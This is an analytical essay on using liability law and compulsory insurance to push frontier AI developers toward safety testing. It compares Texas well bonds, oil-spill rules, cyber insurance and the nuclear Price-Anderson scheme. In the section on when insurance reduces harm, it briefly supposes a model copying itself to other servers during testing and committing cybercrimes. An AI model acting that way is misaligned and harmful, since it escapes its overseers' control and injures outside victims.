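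The evidence on abandoned wells is stronger than the evidence on blowouts. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to particular companies, so the fall in the statewide blowout rate does not show that small operators became safer. But all the results are in the same direction, and the other Texas drilling rules that changed in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural.

Much of the improvement came from companies leaving or shrinking. The operators with the worst environmental records closed, and some wells whose output may not have been worth the damage stopped producing. This is similar to the testing example, where the developer drops its $30 million model when it has to pay for the risk.

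The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, applies the same principle to ships. The operator of most vessels over 300 gross tons must prove to the Coast Guard, through insurance, a bond, a guarantee or its own assets, that it could pay the maximum liability the Act normally imposes. The Coast Guard can keep ships without that proof out of US ports. The established ship insurers refused to provide guarantees because victims could sue a guarantor directly, so new specialist companies provided them instead.

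The amount operators had to prove they could pay was small compared with the cost of the worst spills. For large tankers, the Act originally set it at $1,200 per gross ton, or $114 million for a ship of 95,000 gross tons, roughly the size of the *Exxon Valdez*. Exxon spent about $2 billion cleaning up that spill. Gross negligence removes the limit on an operator's liability but does not raise the amount it must prove it can pay. An operator with few assets could therefore still leave others to pay most of the cost, including a federal fund financed by a tax on oil. Large spills became much rarer after 1990, but the Act also phased out single-hull tankers, so the decline cannot be attributed to proof of financial responsibility alone.

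### How much private insurers can cover

The Texas requirement worked with bonds of $25,000 because an abandoned well costs a few thousand dollars to plug. An AI disaster could cost far more than any insurer will cover. Trout finds that the largest property and casualty policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars. He estimates that a company combining several policies could buy at most about $20 billion in coverage.

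Insurers in the United States held about $1.1 trillion of surplus for property and casualty business in 2023. Surplus is the money an insurer has left after setting aside enough for the claims it expects, and it covers unexpected claims. The same surplus supports policies on the country's homes, cars, factories and hospitals, which Trout very roughly estimates add up to $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover. Insurers can offer that much only because the policies will not all have to pay at once. A single $50 billion policy would put more than 4 percent of the industry's surplus at risk on one company.

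If the developer in the testing example has $5 billion of its own and $20 billion of insurance, it and its insurer together have $25 billion at stake. Halving the chance of disaster saves the insurer $10 million a year in expected claims, which it can pass on as a lower premium, and saves the developer $2.5 million directly. The total, $12.5 million, is five times what the uninsured developer would save but still less than the $20 million the testing costs, so under strict liability the developer again skips the testing.

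The table shows the combined annual value of the testing to a developer and its insurer. The negligence column keeps the favourable assumptions that courts judge care correctly and that a careless company pays for every disaster.

| Developer's assets plus its insurance | Value of testing under strict liability | Value of testing under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $2.5 million | $5 million |
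| $20 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| $25 billion | $12.5 million | $25 million |
| $40 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| $50 billion | $25 million | $50 million |

With $25 billion at stake, the testing is worth paying for under negligence but not under strict liability. If a legislature requires only as much insurance as the market can supply, it could therefore end up with less testing by adopting strict liability than by keeping negligence. Strict liability would still do more to discourage releases that are too risky even after careful testing.

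### Whether AI developers could pay

Trout concludes that four frontier developers, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, could almost certainly pay $20 billion in damages, the most that insurance could realistically cover. When he wrote in 2025, each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A $20 billion judgment would threaten one of them only if borrowing to build data centres had consumed most of its net assets.

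Trout is less sure about the start-ups. He thinks a sudden $20 billion liability would plausibly have bankrupted most of them, leaving victims only partly compensated. Many of their assets are hard to sell, such as algorithms, a brand and the knowledge of staff, who can leave for a rival because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, but one report estimated that it lost $5 billion in 2024. Trout thinks it would probably not have had $20 billion in cash and might or might not have been able to raise it.

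Trout considered xAI safer, partly because Elon Musk backed it and was then worth about $374 billion. This is a weak reason because shareholders normally owe nothing for their company's debts, so victims could reach Musk's fortune only if he chose to put more of it into the company. Trout also pointed to the 200,000 chips in xAI's supercomputer, which he valued at about $4 billion, but could not tell whether the company owned or rented them.

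Some of these figures are far out of date. Trout put Anthropic's valuation at about $60 billion, a fifteenth of the figure reported in May 2026. A company that can raise $30 billion in a single funding round can probably survive a $20 billion judgment. Trout's doubts about the largest start-ups therefore look weaker than they did in 2025, though they may still hold for smaller ones.

A company's valuation can overstate what victims could collect, because it measures what investors expect the company to earn. A disaster serious enough to produce a $20 billion judgment might also convince investors that the company would not make those profits, just when it needed their money. Debt also reduces what victims can collect, because in a US bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid from those assets before accident victims are. A developer with $30 billion of data centres and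 $25 billion of loans secured on them has only $5 billion of their value left for victims, as little as the company in the testing example. Specialized chips might also sell for much less after an accident that made customers wary of AI.

A high valuation gives shareholders a reason to be careful, even if victims could never collect that value. Owners who would lose $900 billion in a bankruptcy have good reason to spend $20 million on testing. Shavell's model counts only a company's current assets, and Trout objects that this leaves out future profits and everything else executives care about. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Trout had expected to find that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem, as he and Weil had argued before, but he now thinks the race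 for market share and the neglect of safety research matter more.

Trout reaches this conclusion by considering only losses small enough to insure. Every developer is judgment-proof against the largest disasters, because the damages would exceed its assets. Suppose a company with $300 billion in assets has a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing $10 trillion of harm. A precaution that halved that chance would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but reduce the company's own expected losses by only $1.5 million a year. If the law required the company to buy $20 billion of insurance, the precaution would be worth another $100,000 a year. Any further cover would have to come from a government.

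## How insurers reduce accidents, and when they fail

Insurance, even when compulsory, makes developers more careful only if insurers can tell which ones are careful. Insurance scholars have long argued about how well insurers do this and whether it makes companies safer.

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that private insurers sometimes regulate safety better than the government could, because they have advantages in collecting the information needed to set standards, namely how people behave and what accidents cost. Regulators on average lack these advantages, and a shorter version for the Cato Institute adds that they aren't paid for performance. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers mostly contain carelessness that insurance encourages. An insured factory owner may install sprinklers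 to get a discount, but an uninsured owner who stood to lose the whole factory might have installed them anyway. According to Trout, both sides accept that insurance sometimes makes accidents rarer than they would be without it, but they disagree about how often and when.

### What insurers do, and what they have to observe

An insurer can inspect an applicant before selling it a policy. The inspector needs access and enough expertise to recognize a danger, such as corroded pipes in a factory. An AI developer would have to open its models, test results and security arrangements to someone able to judge them. An inspection also shows only the company's condition on the day it takes place. Once the policy starts, the insurer bears the loss, so the company has less reason to maintain the precautions the inspector saw.

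The insurer can also make particular safeguards a condition of cover. Many cyber insurers insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout suggests that an AI insurer could insist on protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. Setting a condition takes less knowledge than setting a price, because the insurer doesn't have to work out how much the safeguard reduces the expected loss. But it still has to know that the safeguard works and that the company keeps using it. A company that cares only about staying insured will spend as little as it can on complying, perhaps by protecting most of its accounts but not the old ones.

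To set a risk-based premium, the insurer must know how much each precaution reduces expected losses. Car insurers can learn this from claims, because accidents are common. In the testing example, a developer that did the testing would suffer the $50 billion disaster once in 2,000 years on average, and one that skipped it once in 1,000 years. Both would almost certainly have a clean record when the policy came up for renewal. The insurer would therefore have to assess the testing directly, and the developer would have no financial reason to take any precaution that didn't lower its premium.

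A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, works even if the insurer observes only the loss. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice leads to 100 claims a year of $50,000 each, and the developer pays the first $10,000 of each claim. Deductibles then cost the developer $1 million a year. A fix that halved the number of claims would save it $500,000 a year, so it would be willing to pay $400,000 a year for one. Rare disasters would require a far larger deductible. Halving a 0.1 percent chance of disaster reduces the developer's expected loss by only 0.05 percent of the deductible, so the deductible would have to be $40 billion to make $20 million of testing worthwhile. Abraham and Schwarcz regard deductibles as the absence of insurance, not as a tool of insurers. Trout answers that even small deductibles can change behaviour a good deal, though the experiment he cites concerned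 health insurance, where patients face the cost every time they seek treatment.

Insurers can continue inspecting customers during the policy by monitoring them. Some car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a device record how they drive. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied such a programme in the United States and found that the drivers who signed up were already safer than average, and became about 30 percent safer when monitored. This is good evidence that monitoring changes what people do, at least when the device records the behaviour that causes accidents. Trout points out that an insurer could test a live AI system quite cheaply by red-teaming it, or deliberately trying to make it misbehave. This would work for a model on public sale, but the insurer would need a contractual right of access to test a model that the developer uses only internally.

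After an accident, the insurer investigates the claim and may refuse to pay if the policyholder broke the terms. This gives the company a reason to comply, but also a reason to keep poor records, since the insurer relies on them to find out what happened. With liability insurance, the company and its insurer both gain from hiding the company's mistakes, because neither pays if the victim cannot prove negligence. Trout considers this the worst way for insurance to fail. Shauhin Talesh found an example in employers' insurance against discrimination claims, where insurers concentrated on coaching employers to avoid lawsuits instead of helping them run a fair workplace.

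Insurers can also pay for safety research. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, recall that American insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical products. In 1959 insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which developed crash ratings for cars and lobbied for airbags. Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit insurers with contributing to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile driven over the 20th century, but the institute did not exist for most of that century, and better roads, seat belts and emergency medicine also saved lives. All three have a commercial interest in the comparison, because Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the AI insurance start-up where Trout works. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that car insurance increased traffic deaths by making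 drivers less careful. Both effects may be real, since cars can become safer while drivers become less careful.

An insurer profits from research into accidents only if it finds a cause that many of its customers share and then keeps those customers. A rival that spent nothing on the research can offer the now safer customers a lower price. Insurers with little competition are less likely to lose customers this way, and Trout cites Gebhard Kirchgässner's work on housing insurance in Switzerland as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

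### Boilers, fuel tanks and polluting factories

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, built its business around inspection. A year earlier, boilers on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* had exploded and killed more than 1,100 people. The company's founders blamed such explosions on poor design, corrosion and neglect, which an engineer could look for, though many people still thought the explosions were unforeseeable. Its inspectors examined each boiler before the company insured it and regularly afterwards, and much of the premium paid for these visits.

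This approach suited boilers because an inspector could see or measure most of the dangers, and explosions were common enough for engineers to learn what caused them. The owner also stood to lose a building and a workforce, so owner and insurer mostly shared an interest in preventing explosions. It is hard to say how many the company prevented. Boilers became much safer over the following decades, but steel also improved, and from the early 20th century many states adopted a common engineering code for boilers. Comparing insured and uninsured boilers would not settle the question either, because the company could refuse to insure the worst ones.

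Underground fuel tanks provide better evidence. Tanks at petrol stations can leak into groundwater, and US law requires most owners to show that they could pay for the cleanup. Many states helped by setting up public funds, which generally charged owners the same whatever the condition of their tanks. When Michigan ended its fund in the 1990s, owners there had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were likely to leak. Using records of individual stations over 14 years, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. Michigan had over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years as a result, which saved more than $400 million in cleanup costs. Owners had responded to the higher premiums by closing or replacing leak-prone tanks before they failed.

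The insurers did not have to monitor owners' daily conduct, since a tank's age and construction predict leaks fairly well. But the study doesn't quite answer Abraham and Schwarcz, because it compares private insurance with a public fund that charged flat fees, which is about the worst arrangement for moral hazard. It shows that risk-based premiums lead to fewer accidents than flat fees do, but uninsured owners with enough money to lose might have been just as careful as those with private insurance.

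Research on China's pollution liability insurance has produced conflicting results. Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022) found evidence of moral hazard, in which insurance worsened companies' environmental performance. Beibei Shi and colleagues (2023) studied its effect on emissions and found what Trout reads as a weak improvement at best. He suggests that insurance does little good where pollution is frequent and each incident is minor, because an insurer has little reason to spend money supervising a small policy. This seems plausible, but both studies looked at companies' ordinary pollution, and insurance could have prevented an occasional large spill even if it did nothing about daily emissions.

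### Twenty years of cyber insurance

In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Customers who learned of a breach could sue, and insurers began to cover the cost. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 Ponemon Institute study in which legal expenses averaged $1.07 million per breach, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating it and $170,000 for notifying customers. Insurers later extended their policies to other attacks, including ransomware, which locks a company's data until it pays.

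The US government hoped the cyber insurance market would make computers more secure. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts to Washington to discuss how to help it grow. Insurers were supposed to learn from claims which safeguards worked, offer discounts for them, and update their demands every year, much faster than a regulator could write rules. The market has since grown to $16.6 billion in the United States alone, according to Abraham and Sharkey (2026) in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, and they expect cover for AI to develop in a similar way. But Schwarcz and Wolff find that cyber insurers have helped companies pay the costs of attacks and avoid liability for them, while doing little to prevent them.

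In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff first blame poor data for cyber insurers' failure to reduce attacks. Companies seldom had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, and they kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also adapted to new defences, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled many policyholders' premiums in response.

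Insurers also struggled to judge how secure an applicant was. Most relied on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if the encryption was poorly done. A technical inspection would have revealed more, but brokers and customers wanted a quick process and could go to a competitor. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent money on better security paid the same premium as before, and much of the benefit went to its insurer.

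Insurers also did not know which safeguards to demand. Many required firewalls, encryption and multi-factor authentication without good evidence about which of these mattered most. Their claims files did not always record what protection a company had when it was attacked, because the lawyers whom insurers supplied to oversee investigations feared that plaintiffs would obtain the record. This made it harder to learn how to prevent later attacks.

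Finally, a single flaw in Windows or Amazon Web Services could hit a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold. Many also excluded state-sponsored attacks or attacks on critical infrastructure, which left them with no financial reason to help prevent those attacks.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect all of this to happen again with AI. Many AI incidents go unreported, and the victim of an attack may never learn that a model helped write the malware. Assessing a model's safety takes expertise that most insurers lack, and even specialists disagree about which precautions work. A fault in one widely used model could affect thousands of companies. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers also cannot see which models a business runs, what it uses them for, or whether its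 claimed controls exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and, according to CSIS, never developed a way to verify such claims. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks like self-driving car crashes, which are visible and may be frequent enough to produce reliable statistics.

Some of their evidence is less discouraging than they suggest. They cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13 percent of surveyed companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those had no access controls on their AI systems. If nearly all the breached companies lacked such a basic safeguard, an insurer would at least know one thing to ask for. The study also covered companies in general, and frontier developers, which have large security teams, may have quite different weaknesses.

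Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests from the start. The United States waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, two decades after California's data breach law. Earlier reporting would also have given insurers better data.

### Trout's defence of cyber insurers

Trout argues that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan policyholders' systems continuously and get information from large cloud providers, instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire. They have also agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers probably helped, but technology companies and some regulators also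 promoted it.

Trout also cites the industry's loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 percent. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion, yet the cyber loss ratio that year was only 32.4 percent. It rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the COVID-19 pandemic, and then returned to its earlier level. Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge to 2019, before the pandemic, though the pandemic may have made it worse.

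A healthy loss ratio is compatible with their argument. They accept that crude pricing can keep insurers solvent, and an insurer can profit from customers with terrible security if it charges them enough. Trout concedes that the ratio is little evidence of how well insurers distinguish one policyholder from another, and that exclusions for catastrophes helped keep it low. A study like the one on fuel tanks, comparing attacks on similar companies, some of which paid flat premiums and others risk-based ones, would be much more informative than an industry's profits.

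### Trout's test for when insurance reduces harm

Trout grants that insurance often fails to reduce harm, and he proposes a two-step test for predicting when it will succeed. The first step is to ask whether companies are already taking too little care, and why. If a company would pay for all the harm it caused and judged its risks correctly, insurance could only make it less careful. Insurers can help when something has distorted the company's choices. The company may be judgment-proof, underestimate rare disasters or expect the government to rescue it, or its managers may expect to have moved on before anything goes wrong. An accident at one AI developer could also turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power, but each developer would prefer the others to pay for prevention.

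If a developer neglects safety because the first company to release a powerful model will win the market, even an accurate premium doesn't remove the advantage of being first. The insurer would have to do more, such as research safeguards or refuse to cover companies that lack them. Trout expects this to produce a minimum level of safety, though not the ideal level.

The second step is to ask whether insurers are able and willing to act, which depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market. Insurers are better placed to reduce accidents at large companies than among consumers or small businesses, because large companies keep useful records and one inspection can protect a large policy. They are less able to reduce harms that take decades to appear. Workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, for example, sued decades later, when a higher premium could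 no longer change how their employers had treated them. Fierce competition can also lead insurers to underprice policies and skimp on inspections to win business.

By this test, Trout expects insurance to help most with large accidents that hurt outsiders. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Market pressure does little to prevent such accidents, so insurers have more carelessness to correct. Insurers also try harder when a single loss could hurt them badly. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of their attention. With a new kind of risk, insurers normally sell small policies and learn the right price from the claims. They cannot do that if the first claim might ruin them, so they have to study the causes beforehand.

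Insurers may also refuse to sell the policy. Trout wants the law to require cover because he expects frontier developers to buy too little of it, but he accepts that a duty to buy cover would not by itself make insurers offer it. The evidence that insurers are good at preventing catastrophes is also thinner than he implies. He cites the fuel-tank research as a case of insurance reducing catastrophic pollution, but the leaks that Michigan avoided would have cost roughly $130,000 each to clean up, and he defines a large accident as one costing more than $100 million. Nuclear power, where specialist insurers inspect the plants, is a closer match for catastrophic risk.

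Insurers may also be unable to judge the risk of an AI disaster. Trout compares how insurers fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. Life insurers had modelled pandemics for years and came through fairly well, while many property insurers lost heavily because they had not realized their policies covered losses from long lockdowns. He concludes that insurers can handle a danger they have thought about, even if they know little about it, but do very badly with dangers they never considered. He therefore recommends exercises in which insurers work through possible AI catastrophes in advance.

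Trout is most confident in specialized insurers and in mutual insurers, which their policyholders own. The members of a mutual share the savings when accidents become rarer, so research that helps all of them is worth paying for. They also understand one another's business and have good reason to object when one of them is reckless. A specialist owned by outside investors lacks some of these advantages but can still hire experts in a single industry. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that such insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses.

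Trout also prefers strict liability to negligence, because insurers have more reason to prevent accidents when they can't save money by disputing fault. Under negligence, courts often judge a company's care against common practice, so an insurer that covers a whole industry might prefer to keep common practice undemanding. Trout's historical example is workers' compensation, under which US states in the 1910s made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery explains some of that decline, and Trout does not separate its effect from that of the insurers' work.

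Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't make companies pay for the risks they create unless the law makes them liable. But more liability is not always better. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that the usual case for strict liability ignores its effect on insurance, whose cost could rise by more than the added safety is worth. Strict liability can also encourage testing less than a negligence rule does when a developer and its insurer cannot pay for the whole loss.

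Trout expects insurance to help least with malicious misuse. Companies cannot insure harm they cause on purpose, and a criminal who misuses someone else's model is not the insurer's customer. A developer can insure itself against claims that it carelessly let the crime happen, but its insurer then has to predict what criminals will do as they change tactics. Insurance may also attract criminals, since kidnappers and ransomware gangs may demand more from victims they believe are insured. Better security at one company can also send attackers to another. The few insurers that dominate the kidnap market have limited this problem, and some researchers think this is because a small group can coordinate more easily.

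Cyber insurance deals mainly with deliberate attacks, so it is a hard case by Trout's test, and its record is a poor guide to how insurers would handle accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that AI accidents could in theory be easier to predict than attacks, but they doubt this will help much, because the technology changes too fast for past accidents to be much use in predicting new ones. The two sides hold similar views on misuse. Even so, Trout's proposal for compulsory insurance includes harm from biological and chemical weapons, which a model would most likely cause by helping someone who intended it.

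## Nuclear power: compulsory insurance, shared liability and inspection

The owner of an American nuclear reactor must buy the largest liability policy that private insurers will sell, and must also help pay for a large accident at anyone else's reactor. The insurers' engineers inspect the plants. The arrangement began with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and Trout and others want to adapt parts of it to frontier AI.

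### Why Congress had to create the market

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build reactors. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists the main reasons insurers had to stay away. One accident could be catastrophic, nobody could predict how often accidents would happen, and there were so few reactors that insurers could collect little in premiums and could not spread the risk widely. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers formed pools in which many companies each took a small share of every policy, so that a single accident would not ruin any of them. Even so, they could offer only $60 million of cover, less than 1 percent of Brookhaven's estimate of property damage.

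Congress recognized that liability on this scale would make insurance prohibitively expensive and hold back nuclear power, according to *Senate Report 109-99*. The Price-Anderson Act required operators of large reactors to buy the $60 million policy, committed the government to paying up to $500 million more, and capped total liability at $560 million. Operators paid a fee for the government's commitment, but *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) points out that the fee depended only on a plant's maximum power output. Operators of well-run and badly run plants of equal size therefore paid the same, much as owners of sound and leaky fuel tanks paid the same into Michigan's public fund.

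In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise to pay for accidents with one from the industry. The operator of each large reactor would contribute up to $5 million after a serious accident at any large reactor. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, these pledges came to $400 million. Adding the $160 million that insurers then offered brought the total to the $560 million cap, and the government's share fell to zero. In 1988 Congress raised the pledge to $63 million per reactor and tied it to inflation.

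Almost all of this growth came from reactor owners rather than private insurers. Although the law gave insurers a protected market for 60 years, the cover they offered fell slightly in real terms. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the $60 million policy of 1960 was worth about $518 million in 2019 dollars, while the $450 million policy of 2017 was worth $469 million.

### Who would pay for an accident today

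The current figures come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025). Each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs the public more than that, the owner of every reactor in the scheme pays an equal share of the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. This charge is called a retrospective premium because it is due only after an accident. With 95 reactors in the scheme, it could raise about $15 billion. If that is not enough, the owners pay a surcharge of up to 5 percent, which brings the total, including the site's own insurance, to about $16.3 billion.

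A $10 billion accident would exhaust the site's own policy and leave $9.5 billion for the owners of the 95 reactors to pay, or $100 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives an annual payment limit of $24.7 million per reactor, so the industry would pay about $2.3 billion a year and finish early in the fifth year. The limit protects the owners' finances, but some victims might have to wait years for their money. The table compares this accident with one that costs $50 billion.

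| Who pays | $10 billion accident | $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer of the site | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of all 95 reactors | $9.5 billion | $15.0 billion |
| The same owners, through the surcharge | nothing | $0.8 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | nothing | $33.7 billion |

The last row describes a political promise. If a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the president must send Congress an estimate of the damage, a compensation plan and proposed sources of funding. The Act's stated goal is "full and prompt compensation", but it sets aside no funds and does not specify who must provide them. The court can also limit payments to 15 percent of the cap, or about $2.4 billion, until it approves a plan for dividing the money.

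The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan cost the public more than $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. But the Service calculates that liability for a similar US disaster would be capped at $47.8 billion, because three reactors released radiation at Fukushima and US owners would pay once for each reactor involved.

### How victims claim

The operator's insurance covers anyone who might be legally liable for an accident, so an injured person can claim from the operator without finding out whether the operator, the designer or a maintenance contractor caused it. This arrangement is called channelling. One federal district court can hear all the cases. Channelling also protects suppliers from the kind of lawsuits that drove DuPont out of the implant business, but it means a company that makes a faulty valve has less to fear from an accident the valve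 causes.

Since 1966 the law has also made operators give up most of their defences after a severe release of radiation, which the Act calls an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Victims need not prove that anyone was careless. The operator cannot blame them for their own injuries, and it cannot invoke a filing deadline if they sue within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. They must still prove that radiation from the accident caused their losses. The NRC decides whether a release is severe enough, and it decided that the one at Three Mile Island was not.

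A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters paid evacuated families' living expenses in advance, and families returned several thousand dollars they hadn't used. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

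Other claims took much longer. About 2,000 residents sued over illnesses they blamed on the accident, and a federal court rejected their claims in 1996 for lack of evidence that radiation had caused the illnesses. The last of the litigation ended in 2003. The insurers paid a total of about $71 million, of which Arceneaux and colleagues attribute $42 million to claims and $29 million to expenses. The private cover then available was $140 million, so the other reactors' owners paid nothing. No accident since has exceeded the private cover either.

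The scheme has therefore covered evacuation costs and lost wages quickly, but it has never had to collect a retrospective premium. It also did not make the illness claims easier to prove.

### Why owners watch one another

Sharing the cost equally weakens the operator's own liability. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a $10 billion accident, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $500,000 of expected public harm a year. Its value is divided as follows:

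- The reactor's owner saves $5,000 a year in expected retrospective premiums.
- The site's insurer saves $25,000 in expected claims.
- The owners of the other 94 reactors save $470,000 between them.

The owner has another reason to be careful, because an accident could destroy a plant worth billions. But for harm to the public, the other owners together have 94 times as much reason to want the precaution as the company that would have to take it, so they need a way to make that company act.

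Because the charge is equal, the owner of the safest plant would also owe as much as the owner of the most dangerous one. Arceneaux and colleagues cite an NRC review of earthquakes, fires and other external hazards, in which the estimated chance of core damage varied by several orders of magnitude from plant to plant.

### The insurers' engineers

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells all the private liability policies, employs engineers and radiation specialists who inspect the plants it covers. According to the pool's *Engineering for Safety*, they assess risks for underwriting and pricing, recommend ways to prevent or limit losses, and help investigate claims. They also review unusual events and planned changes to a plant, and their work starts before a reactor is built. *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), from the insurance broker WTW, includes an interview with one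 of the pool's engineering directors about how insurers examine new projects.

The pool bases its premiums on a reactor's type, size and location, and adjusts them for how well the plant performs. It sets aside part of each premium and can refund it about ten years later if claims across the industry have been low. These refunds give owners a small shared interest in safety, as a mutual insurer would.

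The premiums are too small to influence an owner much. The average for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. Even if a good inspection cut that by 20 percent, the owner would save only $220,000 a year, which a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns in five and a half hours by selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour. The pool has more power as the only seller of a policy that the NRC requires, because a plant that could not satisfy the insurers would risk losing that coverage.

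Plant owners have more at stake in their own property than in liability to others. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. After the accident, the NRC required owners to carry insurance for stabilizing and decontaminating a damaged site, and the minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the plant owners' mutual insurer, sells this insurance.

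NEIL has its own panel of nuclear engineers. After heavy losses, it can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*. It has never done so, but it requires members to keep a good credit rating or post collateral in case it has to. This addresses the judgment-proof problem before an accident, and more directly than the liability scheme does.

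### INPO and peer pressure

Plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994), a history of INPO's early years, takes its title from the owners' belief that another accident anywhere could close every plant in the country. INPO sends inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, to check each plant's equipment and watch how people work. It then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5.

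INPO has no legal power to close a plant. Its early leaders, who came largely from the nuclear navy, relied on embarrassment. At an annual meeting, chief executives learned how their plants compared with everyone else's. NEIL also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, and it insures only INPO members.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what this pressure could and could not achieve. INPO criticized the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter about the company's management, and its top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's backing, and the case supports him, since the executives kept their jobs despite INPO's criticism until the NRC acted.

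In a blog post comparing reactors with frontier AI, Reddy suggests that owners created INPO partly because another company's negligence could cost them a retrospective premium. This was probably a minor motive. In 1979 an owner could have owed at most $5 million per reactor, which was trivial next to the loss of the plant. Congress raised the maximum to $63 million only after INPO had been operating for more than eight years.

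### What made reactors safer

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Insurers, INPO and the NRC all claim to have contributed, but their effects are hard to separate because nearly every plant was subject to all three. John Gudgel's doctoral dissertation at George Mason University (2022) uses nuclear power as a case study of insurance as a private regulator. A case study can document what the insurers did, but there was no group of similar uninsured plants for comparison.

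The timing suggests that liability insurers were not the main cause of the safety improvements. They had covered reactors for more than 20 years before Three Mile Island, and the largest improvements came only after INPO was founded and the NRC tightened its rules. From 1988 the NRC also asked owners to look for weak points specific to each plant, many of which were cheap to fix. The agency later built a separate risk model for every plant, and in 2000 it introduced a new inspection system. In 2019 its inspectors recorded 422 problems and judged more than 99 percent of them to be of very low significance, though the NRC was assessing an industry it oversees.

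Owners also had a commercial motive for safety, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) studied plants whose owners moved from regulated prices to competitive electricity markets. It found that safety did not get worse and that some measures of it improved. The commercial motive may therefore explain part of the industry's progress.

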